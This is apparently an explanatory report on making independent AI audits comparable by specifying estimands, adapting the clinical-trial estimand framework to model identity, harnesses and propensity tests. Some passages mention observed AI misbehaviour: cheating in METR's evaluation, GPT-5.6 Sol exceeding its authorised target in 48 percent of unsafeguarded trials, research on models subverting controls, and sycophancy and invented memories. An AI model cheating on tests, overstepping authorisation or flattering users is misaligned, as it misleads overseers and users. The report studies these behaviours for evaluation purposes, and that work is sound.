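# How Independent AI Audits Can Specify Comparable Targets and Pool Their Results

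## What is an audit target, and why do audits of the same model disagree?

An independent AI audit is an examination of an AI system by people outside the company that built it. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), uses the term "third-party assessment" for work in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a model or system. Auditors often report their result as a number, such as the share of tasks a model completed. The target of an audit, which statisticians call the estimand, is the exact quantity the auditors set out to estimate. Two audits of one model can have different targets even when their reports have the same title.

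Two teams can audit the same model and report different success rates without either making a mistake. In an invented example, Teams A and B test the same named model on "security tasks". Team A reports a success rate of 62 percent and Team B reports 41 percent. Both gave the model the same 200 tasks, and it behaved identically for both. On the first attempt, it solved 82 tasks, tried and failed at 88, and refused to start 30. Team B allowed one attempt and counted refusals as failures, so it divided 82 by 200 and got 41 percent. Team A wanted to know what the model can do when it does not refuse, so it left out the 30 refused tasks and allowed a second attempt at each of the 88 failures. The model solved 23 of them on the second attempt, for a total of 105 successes in 170 tasks, or 62 percent.

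Real teams would differ in more ways than these two. They may test different versions of a model sold under one product name. For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) had access to both the final version and a "railfree" one, which, judging by its name, lacks the usual guardrails. One team may give the model a command line and hours of computing, while another gives it a chat window. "Security tasks" may mean puzzles with a hidden password or flaws in software that people actually run. Either a program or a person may decide what counts as solved. Teams must also decide how to treat runs that go wrong, and METR warned that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Teams may also have different amounts of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business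 days with the Astra model before its release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, it cut the scope of its assessment and in the end got four.

Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes legislation on independent verification, told NPR that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. Academics, government agencies and consulting firms also take part. Much now depends on their findings. At the end of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside the leading laboratories, as Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That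 Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reported in November. An official who receives two conflicting audits under such rules has to know whether the auditors disagree about the model or asked different questions. Many evaluators doubt that their science is ready for this. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR how hard it is to make sure that results hold outside the test setting, and CDT calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a 2026 forum post, says that figures people cite side by side are rarely comparable because the methods behind them differ. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises an October 2024 workshop where speakers had already asked for more standardised processes and a shared terminology.

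### Target, estimator and estimate

Medicine has such a terminology. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and pharmaceutical companies agree on technical guidelines, adopted it in 2019 in a supplement to its guideline on trial statistics. This supplement, the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (E9(R1)), defines an estimand as a precise description of the treatment effect that answers a trial's clinical question. An estimator is the method of analysis that computes a value for the estimand from the data, and an estimate is that value.

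Team B's target is the share of a stated population of security tasks that the model solves on a single attempt, with refusals counted as failures. Its estimator is the number of tasks solved divided by the number sampled. Its estimate is 41 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about plus or minus seven points if the 200 tasks are a random sample from the population.

A little notation makes the gap between the teams exact. Let *r* be the probability that the model refuses a task, *p* the probability that it solves a task on the first attempt if it does not refuse, and *q* the probability that a second attempt succeeds where the first one failed. Then:

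- Team A's target = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*
- Team B's target = (1 − *r*) × *p*

In the invented data, *r* is 0.15, *p* is 0.48 and *q* is 0.26, which gives 0.62 for Team A and 0.41 for Team B. More tasks would narrow both confidence intervals but would not close the gap between the two rates. A reader can convert either team's rate into the other's with *r*, *p* and *q*, but not with the two rates alone, so the counts behind a headline rate are often more useful than the rate itself.

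Teams can also agree on a target and still disagree because one of them uses a biased estimator. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, give the example of programs that sort 400 photographs of 40 people by person. They score each program with the F-score, an average of precision (the share of the pairs it put together that belong together) and recall (the share of the pairs that belong together that it put together). Over all 400 photographs, a program that makes 30 groups scores 0.87 and one that makes 60 groups scores 0.73. Evaluators can seldom label a whole dataset, so Binette and Reiter simulated, 20,000 times, an evaluator who labels only the photographs of ten people picked at random. This evaluator preferred the worse program in 66 percent of the simulations. The small sample has ten matching pairs for every hundred non-matching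 ones, compared with about two in the full set, and this difference biases the estimate of precision. The target is sound in this example, so a better estimator would fix the problem, but no estimator could resolve the disagreement between Teams A and B.

### The five attributes of a target in a clinical trial

Drury, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*, trace ICH's supplement to a 2010 report by the US National Research Council that criticised how trials then handled missing data. Regulators also worried about analyses that kept only the patients who had followed the trial's protocol exactly, because dropping the others can leave treated and untreated groups that are no longer alike. Both problems involved the same unanswered question of which effect a trial should estimate when patients stop taking a drug or add another. A statistician who decides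 what to do with these patients' later measurements is choosing that effect, often without saying so.

*The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a trial comparing the asthma drug dupilumab with a placebo. The outcome was FEV1, the volume of air a patient can force out in one second, measured at week 12. Some patients stopped the drug early, and some needed rescue treatment when their asthma flared up. The investigators described their analysis as "intention to treat", which usually means counting every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever happens afterwards. But they treated all measurements after an early stop or a rescue as missing, and their statistical model in effect filled the gaps. They therefore estimated the effect dupilumab would have had if everybody had kept taking it and nobody had needed rescue. Readers would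 have to understand how the model works to discover this, and many would assume from the label that the figure covered patients as they really behaved.

ICH asks investigators to settle the matter in advance by writing down five attributes:

- the population of patients that the question concerns;
- the treatment conditions, meaning the treatment of interest and whatever the trial compares it with;
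- the variable, or endpoint, which is what the investigators record for each patient;
- the handling of intercurrent events, which are events after the start of treatment that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists at all;
- the population-level summary, such as a difference between two means.

For the asthma trial the attributes fit into one sentence. The target is the difference in mean FEV1 at week 12 between dupilumab and placebo, each on top of standard care, in patients with uncontrolled persistent asthma, if they continued the drug throughout and used no rescue treatment. Another team could reasonably prefer the effect with rescue treatment as part of ordinary care. That is a different target, and the same trial might give it a different value. (ICH offers five strategies for such events, and a team can use different ones for different events.)

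ICH also insists that researchers start with the clinical question, then define the target, and only then choose the trial design and method of analysis. The available data should not determine the target. Researchers may still go through these steps more than once, since a target is of little use if no feasible trial can estimate it reliably.

The idea has spread quickly. Kahan and colleagues report that regulators in Europe, the United States, Canada, Singapore, China, Switzerland and Taiwan now require estimands in applications for new medicines. Six years after the guideline was adopted, an industry working group was still compiling points in it that need clarifying (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025, *Topics requiring clarification*). Zeng, in *Interpreting the Estimand Framework From a Causal Inference Perspective*, objects that describing the attributes in words does not define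 a causal effect, which requires a formula comparing what would happen to the same people under each treatment. Drury and colleagues consider the verbal and mathematical descriptions complementary, and think the verbal one is easier for people who are not mathematicians. Zeng's objection still matters for auditors, because a team can fill in all five lines with phrases such as "security tasks" and "success" without defining a target.

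### From patients to AI systems

Most of the attributes have a natural counterpart in an AI audit.

| Attribute in ICH's guideline | In the asthma trial | In an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients with uncontrolled persistent asthma | The tasks that the result is meant to describe and, if people take part, the users |
| Treatment conditions | Dupilumab or placebo, each with standard care | The system under test (the model with its settings, safeguards and tools) and the baseline, if there is one |
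| Variable | FEV1 at week 12 | What the judge records for each run, such as solved or not solved |
| Intercurrent events | Stopping early, rescue treatment | Deviations: refusals, cheating, tool failures |
| Summary | Difference in means | A success rate, or a difference between two rates |

"Population" is the trial term that fits audits worst. In a trial it almost always means patients. In an audit it can mean tasks, systems or human users, and each choice gives a different target. Teams A and B sampled tasks and held the model fixed, so their confidence intervals account for chance in which tasks were drawn and don't apply to any other model. A study of whether a chatbot helps beginners with laboratory work samples people, and fifty beginners who attempt one task each can provide very little evidence about other tasks. A claim about "frontier models" in general would need a sample of models,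 and there are few to draw from. An audit target therefore has to specify everything that could vary and whether the auditors sampled it or held it fixed.

"Treatment" raises a different problem, because many capability tests have none. ICH defines an estimand as a comparison of what the outcomes would be in the same patients under different conditions. Teams A and B measure only how often the model succeeds, without comparing it to anything. The framework still covers them, since ICH extends its principles to trials with a single group, and Kahan and colleagues note that researchers in descriptive epidemiology and prognostic modelling also use the word "estimand". The target of such an audit is descriptive. A report makes a mistake if it concludes from the success rate alone that the model would be a real help to attackers, because that depends on what attackers can do without the model,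 which the audit didn't measure.

What a model achieves depends on prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts. Evaluators adjust these to bring out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. Elicitation belongs with the treatment conditions, which ICH already allows to be a whole regimen. Two audits with different elicitation are, in effect, like two trials that give different doses of the same drug. Tests with more components also have more to specify. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents brings in many more sources of variance.

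Deviations also need care, because the same event can play different roles in different audits. For example, a refusal interrupts a test of hacking skill but is the outcome auditors look for in a test of safeguards.

An auditor can run the same task with and without a given tool, from the same starting state, and see both outcomes. In a medical trial, each patient receives one treatment and nobody can observe how that patient would have done on the other, so researchers assign treatments at random to make the groups alike. Auditors lose this advantage when the test includes human users, because people remember what they did the first time.

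Binette and Reiter have adapted ICH's framework to machine learning. The evaluator first names the objective and the subject of the evaluation, which may be a training algorithm, a trained model or a whole system. The target has four components: the scope, or population, that the evaluation should cover; how the evaluator acquires and handles the data; the metric; and the aggregation, which ICH calls the summary. Binette and Reiter add a method for estimating uncertainty, and they want all of this at the front of the report, where an outside reader can check it, instead of in footnotes and caveats. They mention AI auditing as one possible use.

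The list no longer has separate items for treatment conditions and intercurrent events. This matters little for a benchmark of fixed questions, but ICH's longer list is safer for audits of agents. An agent that works for hours with tools can refuse halfway, lose its connection or come across the answer file, and an evaluator whose only heading for such events is "data handling" may well forget to decide how to count them.

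Binette and Reiter add attention to data. Binette had earlier evaluated a system that groups patent records by inventor. The people who labelled the correct groups could start from the system's own output and repair it, and they tended to leave doubtful groupings alone. The resulting score measured the distance between the system's output and a repaired version of that output, so only fairly obvious errors counted. Binette and Reiter argue that the evaluators should have stated this distance as their target, instead of claiming to estimate the true score and listing the labelling as a caveat.

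However, if every team writes its own labelling habits into its target, no two teams will share one. ICH keeps the target separate from the method so that teams with different methods can measure the same quantity. Auditors who want comparable results would do better to state the common target first, then report separately where their data fell short of it. When the shortfall is too large to correct, as it was with the inventors, it is more honest to rename the target.

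### Replicating, comparing and pooling

How closely two targets have to match depends on what somebody wants to do with the two results.

Replicating an audit means estimating the same target again by the same method to check the result. All the target's attributes must be identical, and the original team must describe its method fully; ICH asks for enough detail for a third party to repeat the analysis precisely. Suppose a third invented team follows Team B's rules with a fresh random sample of 200 tasks from the same population. Its result should fall within about ten points of Team B's in nineteen cases out of twenty. A much larger gap would suggest that the system had changed or that Team B had left something out of its description. The replication would not show whether Team B's target was worth estimating.

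When two results are compared to find the effect of one attribute, such as the model, the targets should differ only in that attribute. Teams A and B's targets differ in both the treatment of refusals and the number of attempts. Because the invented records are complete, one can still separate the two effects. Leaving out the refusals raises the rate from 41 to 48 percent, and the second attempts raise it from 48 to 62. Published reports seldom allow this. Even when the listed attributes match, the targets can differ if the task population is vague. Binette and Reiter show a benchmark on which the ranking of two models reverses between the easy questions and the hard ones.

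Pooling, which means combining several estimates into one, has the strictest requirements. The estimates must share a target, or the analyst must explain how the targets vary and what the combined figure describes. The average of 62 and 41 is 51.5, which is not the model's success rate under either team's rules. ICH warns that merging data from several trials without specifying the estimand behind each could mislead, and recommends that anyone planning to combine trials write a suitable estimand into all the protocols beforehand. Even when the targets match, the results may differ by more than sampling error can explain. Statisticians call this remaining variation heterogeneity, and it is worth studying only after the analyst has resolved the obvious differences in target.

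OpenAI's newest arrangement with outside evaluators shows how far practice is from this. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four organisations would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will run two assessments around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, one of alignment and one of monitoring, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

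Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Differences in scope are not a fault in themselves, and AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks companies to take in several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish how their conclusions differ. Unequal access is harder to defend, because an assessor who finds nothing may have seen less. Readers of the eventual reports will also need to know each audit's target, meaning what it examined, as well as its conclusions.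 If Apollo Research found models trying to escape control and Transluce judged OpenAI's internal tests to be sound, both findings could be true, and averaging them would make no sense.

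## Which system was tested?

An audit report usually names a model, such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" or "Qwen3.6-27B". From the name, readers can roughly identify the weights (the numbers learned in training) that were tested, but not who ran them, on what software, or with which limits, hidden instructions, filters and tools. Any of these can change the result even when the model name is the same.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only the inference engine, the program that turns a model's weights and a prompt into text. They ran five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a reference engine and five alternatives. They kept the hardware, prompts and numerical precision the same, and each engine always picked the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). One small model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, correctly answered 78.5 percent of a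 set of school maths problems on the reference engine and 61.9 percent on another, Ollama. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts that get round safety training, varied by 8.9 points between engines.

Most of the gaps were much smaller. Qwen3 30B's score varied by less than a tenth of a point on the same maths problems, and the models kept their ranking in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. But an auditor can't tell in advance whether a given model's score will vary as little as Qwen3 30B's or as much as the DeepSeek model's. Readers can't tell either. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines and found that machine learning papers rarely name the one they used.

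### What has to be pinned

Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, offer the most explicit definition so far. IB² (IBIB in the name of its code repository) is a protocol for testing AI systems on office work. It defines a system under test by eight components:

- the model, with its exact revision;
- the serving route, meaning the provider that runs the model, with automatic switching to other providers turned off;
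- the numerical precision, since a provider can store each weight in 16 bits or, more cheaply and coarsely, in 8 or 4;
- the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers;
- the limits on context length, output length, images and tool calls, as the testers observed them;
- the tools;
- the required output format;
- the harness, or scaffold, in which the model runs.

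An auditor should add the date, the system prompt, the safeguards and the other inference settings, which this list doesn't include separately. Temperature, one of those settings, controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Setting it to zero doesn't make a hosted model fully repeatable, according to *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. One reason is that providers process requests in batches.

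A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates. Safeguards can matter just as much. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of trials of one test "without production safeguards", so that figure describes a different system from the one customers use.

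How much of this an outside auditor can see depends on who runs the model. Auditors who run open weights on their own machines can record everything. Auditors testing a hosted model know which prompts and settings they sent, and can usually read the model identifier, the token counts and the reason a reply ended. They can find the real limits by testing them. According to Stenstrom and colleagues, they can't see the inference engine and its version, the template that formats the conversation, the parser that reads the model's tool calls, the caching methods or the hardware. They can see the precision only if the provider discloses it. In a finished product such as a coding assistant, the system prompt and scaffold may be hidden too. InfoQ (2026) reported complaints from Reddit users that Anthropic's Claude Code hands tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expected, which only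 its detailed logs show.

Auditors can partly check what a provider tells them. Suppose a provider secretly sends a fraction *ε* of requests to a cheaper model, and an auditor can detect each diverted reply with probability *q*. Each reply the auditor collects then reveals the switch with probability *εq*. To keep the chance of missing the switch below *δ*, the auditor needs about ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*) replies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses this formula. For example, the auditor needs about 100 replies if the provider diverts 10 percent of requests, the chance of detecting each diverted reply is 30 percent, and the accepted risk of missing the switch is 5 percent. Running the model at lower numerical precision is harder to detect, because whether it visibly changes the replies depends on the prompts and the model.

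Honest providers also differ from one another, so a naive test will wrongly flag some of them. *API-TAIL* (2026) handles this by comparing the returned text with text from a local copy of the claimed model under many legitimate configurations. On 26 honest endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model), its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. It detected a 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The method needs a local copy of the model, which outsiders don't have if the weights are closed. For those models, the auditor depends on the developer's word or access from inside the company.

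### The same weights by different routes

Under IB², testers first publish a request contract, a list of what any route must handle. The contract in Stenstrom and colleagues' study includes thirteen images in one request, a catalogue of 25 tools, an answer longer than 32,768 tokens and replies in a strict machine-readable format. Testers run ten probes on the route before giving it any task. Seven test whether it can do the work, and three test whether it discloses enough about usage and cost and follows the required rules on data retention. A route that fails a probe gets no score, since a zero would suggest that the model had attempted the tasks and failed. If a route passes the probes but later breaks down on a task, the failure counts toward its score.

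Stenstrom and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B through three providers, with the same weights, the same 8-bit precision and the same 128 tasks.

| Provider | Score out of 100 | Result of the probes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | 26.12 | Accepted at most four images per request |
| CoreWeave | 62.25 | Stopped at 32,768 tokens, although it advertised 262,144 |
| Withheld | 68.27 | Passed all ten |

These gaps do not measure provider quality. A limit of four images is no problem for most conversations, and Stenstrom and colleagues have no evidence that thirteen images are typical of office work. Each provider had only one run, and the full set of probes was ready only after the first two runs. The third provider's terms forbid benchmarking, so its name stays secret and nobody else can repeat that test.

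A second comparison is closer to an ordinary disagreement between auditors. Qwen3.8-27B scored 77.38 through one provider and 82.54 through another, and both providers handled the contract. But the two runs also used different harness versions and tool-call parsers, so the 5.16-point difference is the joint effect of all three changes.

IB² separates two targets that reports often merge. The first is the system's result on these exact 128 tasks, which is the published score. It has no sampling error from the choice of tasks because the system attempted all of them. The second is whether a difference between two systems would hold on a new set of tasks built in the same way. The interval around the difference is for this second target, and for the two Qwen3.8-27B runs it goes from 0.11 to 10.60 points. Neither target covers how much a score would change if the same system repeated the same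 tasks, which would take more than one run to measure.

Stenstrom and colleagues all work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to companies, and their tasks are private. The probes also missed a problem with a system built on the GLM-5.2 model, which passed all ten but then lost points for wrapping 23 otherwise valid answers in ordinary prose. A more lenient parser would have accepted those answers. The procedure is more useful to other auditors than the scores because they can apply it to public tasks with their own contract.

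### Two scores for one model on one day

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary.

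The two headline scores differ in reasoning effort as well, because each is the best result for its harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Scores from the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ by about 36 points when both run at maximum reasoning effort, and by about 80 points when both run at low effort. The gap changes because reasoning effort greatly affects scores in the Standard harness but hardly affects them in the Provider Adapter. No fixed correction can therefore convert scores from one harness to the other.

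OpenAI had described the mechanism two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

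The Standard harness is suited to comparing models from different companies under one minimal interface. The Provider Adapter is suited to measuring how well a model does with the context management its developer built for it, which is closer to what OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI recommends comparing models under such production settings. That is reasonable for a buyer, but it tests each company's model and software together, so it can't show which of the two caused a difference in results.

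ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels. Without the labels, readers easily mix them up. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

### One system, all users' systems or a class of models

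Even a perfect description of the tested system does not determine which systems the result should apply to. An auditor may want to draw conclusions about one fixed system, all the configurations users encounter, or a whole class of models.

To test one fixed system, the auditor keeps every component unchanged and samples only tasks and repeated runs. The result supports a claim about that system, on the population the tasks were drawn from, for the period of the test.

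A claim about what users encounter also requires a sample of configurations. The target is the sum of *w* × *θ* over all configurations, where *w* is a configuration's share of use and *θ* is its success rate. Usually only the developer knows the shares. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude through its own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, on three kinds of hardware. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. It affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The peak was 0.18 percent on Bedrock, and the share stayed below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user who reached a wrong server tended to stay there. A hundred requests from one session would have revealed little about how common the fault was, so an auditor with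 this target should spread runs over access channels, accounts, regions and times of day.

The average across the sampled configurations describes typical use. It is the wrong figure for misuse because an attacker can choose the configuration that helps them most, so an auditor concerned about attackers should look for that one. Open-weight models have no complete list of configurations to sample from, since anyone can run the weights on any engine and remove the safeguards.

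For a class such as "frontier models", the auditor has to sample models, and a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. The eleven systems in the IB² study scored between 41.10 and 88.34. If they were a random sample from a larger class, the estimated class average would be about 73, plus or minus ten points, and a new model could plausibly score anywhere from about 39 to 100. But Stenstrom and colleagues chose the eleven deliberately. Three are versions of GPT-5.6 and three are Qwen models, and models from the same family probably resemble one another more than randomly chosen ones would. An auditor can avoid the problem by precisely defining a small class, such as every model that five named companies released in 2026, and testing every model in it. The result then applies only to those models and not to ones released the next year.

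### Models that change during an audit

A hosted model can change between the first and last tasks of an audit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. Two providers that the researchers asked would not discuss details, though one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

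Developers can take weeks to notice faults in their own systems. The Sonnet 4 fault began on 5 August 2025, and Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September. Its own evaluations had missed the damage. Such damage is easy to miss. If misrouted requests had succeeded half as often as others, Team B's 41 percent would have fallen only to about 38 even in the worst hour, well within its margin of seven points. In spring 2026 Anthropic had to explain a decline in Claude Code as well. The causes included a change to the default reasoning effort and a system prompt line against wordiness that Anthropic added on 16 April and withdrew on 20 April. Each change reached a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, and at first neither Anthropic's staff nor its evaluations could reproduce the problems users reported.

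Repeating the audit's tasks is a poor way to detect such changes. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall from 41 to 31 percent, Team B would need about 360 fresh tasks before the change and another 360 after it. Monitoring the output directly is cheaper. The hourly checks requested a single token and recorded the model's probabilities for the candidate tokens, at an estimated cost of 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. Many endpoints don't return probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* demonstrates a method on 131 endpoints that needs only their text output. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) combines a fixed set of prompts with a statistical test that remains valid however often the auditor checks the results. All these methods detect changes in output, which may not affect the capability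 being audited.

To establish the period for which a result holds, an auditor can send a fixed set of short prompts before the first task, at regular intervals during the audit and after the last task, and log the time of every run. If these checks find no change, the result holds from the first check to the last, provided the checks could have detected a change. If they do find one, the auditor should report the runs before and after it separately, because an average of the two would describe neither system. The logged times also help if a provider later admits to a fault. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's notice that some requests to Claude Opus 4.1 were affected by a fault from 17:30 UTC on 25 August 2025 until 02:00 on 28 August. An auditor who had logged the time of every run could have found and repeated exactly the runs from that period.

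A pre-release version is a separate system, even if it later goes on sale under the same name. Its result carries over to the release only if either the developer confirms that the weights are identical and lists every change in prompts, settings and safeguards, or the auditors test both versions on the same tasks. Such a bridging test needs a fair number of tasks. Suppose that, out of 200 tasks, the released version fails 20 that the earlier one solved and solves 10 that the earlier one failed. The success rate has dropped by five points, but the 95 percent interval runs from roughly no change to a drop of ten, so "no significant difference" would be a misleading summary.

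### The minimum identity record

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to log the model version, the provider, the exact version of their code, all relevant settings and whether safeguards were on. The record below, with invented entries for Team B's audit, adds the dates, the tested limits, a stability check and how the auditors know each entry. Auditors should write "unknown" for anything they could not find out, so that a second team doesn't assume a default.

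| Field | Team B's entry | How Team B knows |
|---|---|---|
| Model and revision | Model X, snapshot of 2 June | Identifier returned with every reply |
| Release status | Public release | Developer's statement |
| Dates | 8 to 12 June, with a time for every run | Own logs |
| Provider and route | Developer's own API, no switching | Developer's documentation |
| Precision, engine, hardware | Unknown | Developer declined to say |
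| Limits | 200,000 tokens of context, 32,000 of output | Own probes |
| System prompt | Full text attached; any hidden additions unknown | Own files |
| Inference settings | Temperature 1, high reasoning effort | Sent with every request |
| Safeguards | Production filters on | Developer's statement |
| Tools, scaffold, output format | Command line; code version attached | Own code |
| Stability check | 50 short prompts, three times a day; no change found | Prompts and replies attached |

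Before running any tasks, a second team can send the same 50 prompts and compare the replies with Team B's. If they differ by more than Team B's own replies did between checks, the second team is probably testing a different system.

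## What capability or behaviour is probed, on which tasks and with how much effort?

Even when two teams test the same system, they may want to know different things about it. "Cyber capability" could mean finding flaws in software, writing programs that exploit them, moving through a company's network or tricking employees into giving up their passwords. A model may be good at one of these and poor at another. Cyber capability is what researchers call a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly.

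The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to define the construct before they run anything. They should say in operational terms what the system has to do, state what the test covers and leaves out, and identify component skills so that they can measure these separately. For Team B's invented audit, the result might read:

- Definition: given a command line and the address of another machine, the system finds a flaw in a program on that machine and uses it to read a hidden password.
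- Scope: well-known types of flaw that a professional would need between ten minutes and 12 hours to exploit.
- Exclusions: deceiving people, avoiding detection, and attacks that cross several machines.
- Component skills: finding the flaw, writing the exploit and running it.

If Team B records how far each run got, a reader can tell a system that never finds the flaw from one that finds it but can't write the exploit. Team B also has to avoid testing unrelated skills. If the password sits in an enormous log file, the task partly tests how well the model handles long documents.

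Auditors should state what a test excludes as carefully as what it covers, because readers tend to assume that "cyber" covers everything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, tests short and long attacks separately. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the short-attack test as a suite of 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden string, and the long-attack test, The Last Ones, as a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the short-attack suite, but that its average progress on The Last Ones levelled off short of the full 32 steps. A report that gave only the short-attack result would make the model look close to perfect at "cyber".

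The Network warns that automatic grading also leads evaluators to favour capabilities that a machine can score. Stealth is often missing from the tests because, while a program can easily check a password, it is hard to automate a check of whether a real security team would have noticed the attack.

### At best, typically or unprompted

Auditors may want to know what a system can do at best, what it typically does, or how often it does something nobody asked for. They often report all three as the same kind of percentage.

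McFadyen and colleagues separate best from typical performance. They ran each task five times under each set of conditions. A model's "reach" is the share of tasks it solved in at least two runs, and its "reliability" is how often it succeeded on the tasks within its reach. A model that solves every task in exactly two of five runs has a reach of 100 percent and a reliability of 40 percent. Reach is the better measure of what an attacker who can keep trying could do with the model, and reliability is more useful to a company that wants to hand over work without checking it.

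The two also differ in what the model learns during the test. In half of the runs on five benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues told the model after each answer whether it was right, before it tried again. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, further tries raised the success rate by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. A hacker gets such feedback automatically, since an exploit either works or fails, but a person who asks a model a hard factual question usually doesn't. Even without feedback, the main analysis counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

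Propensity tests measure what a system does unprompted, and the Network's guidance leaves them out. An auditor who works hard to bring out the behaviour defeats the purpose of such a test, because the result then describes what the system can be pushed into. Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, compares 360 pairs of replies for three unwanted traits, namely flattering the user, encouraging dependence and inventing memories. In each pair, one reply was written under a prompt designed to induce a trait and the other under a neutral prompt. An AI judge found the trait in 61 percent of the induced replies. Its total count implies that it found a trait in only about four of the 360 neutral replies, or 1 percent.

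Shin then shows that the choice of question can change which detection tool looks better. Shin compared a small model of Shin's own, built for this purpose, with a large general-purpose model acting as a judge. Shin scored both on all 720 replies against two questions: whether the reply came from an inducing prompt ("exposure"), and whether the trait appeared in it ("manifestation"). The score is the AUROC, the probability that a tool rates a randomly chosen positive reply above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

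| Question | Small model | Large judge, yes or no | Large judge, confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.804 | 0.718 | 0.834 |
| Manifestation | 0.690 | 0.811 | 0.958 |

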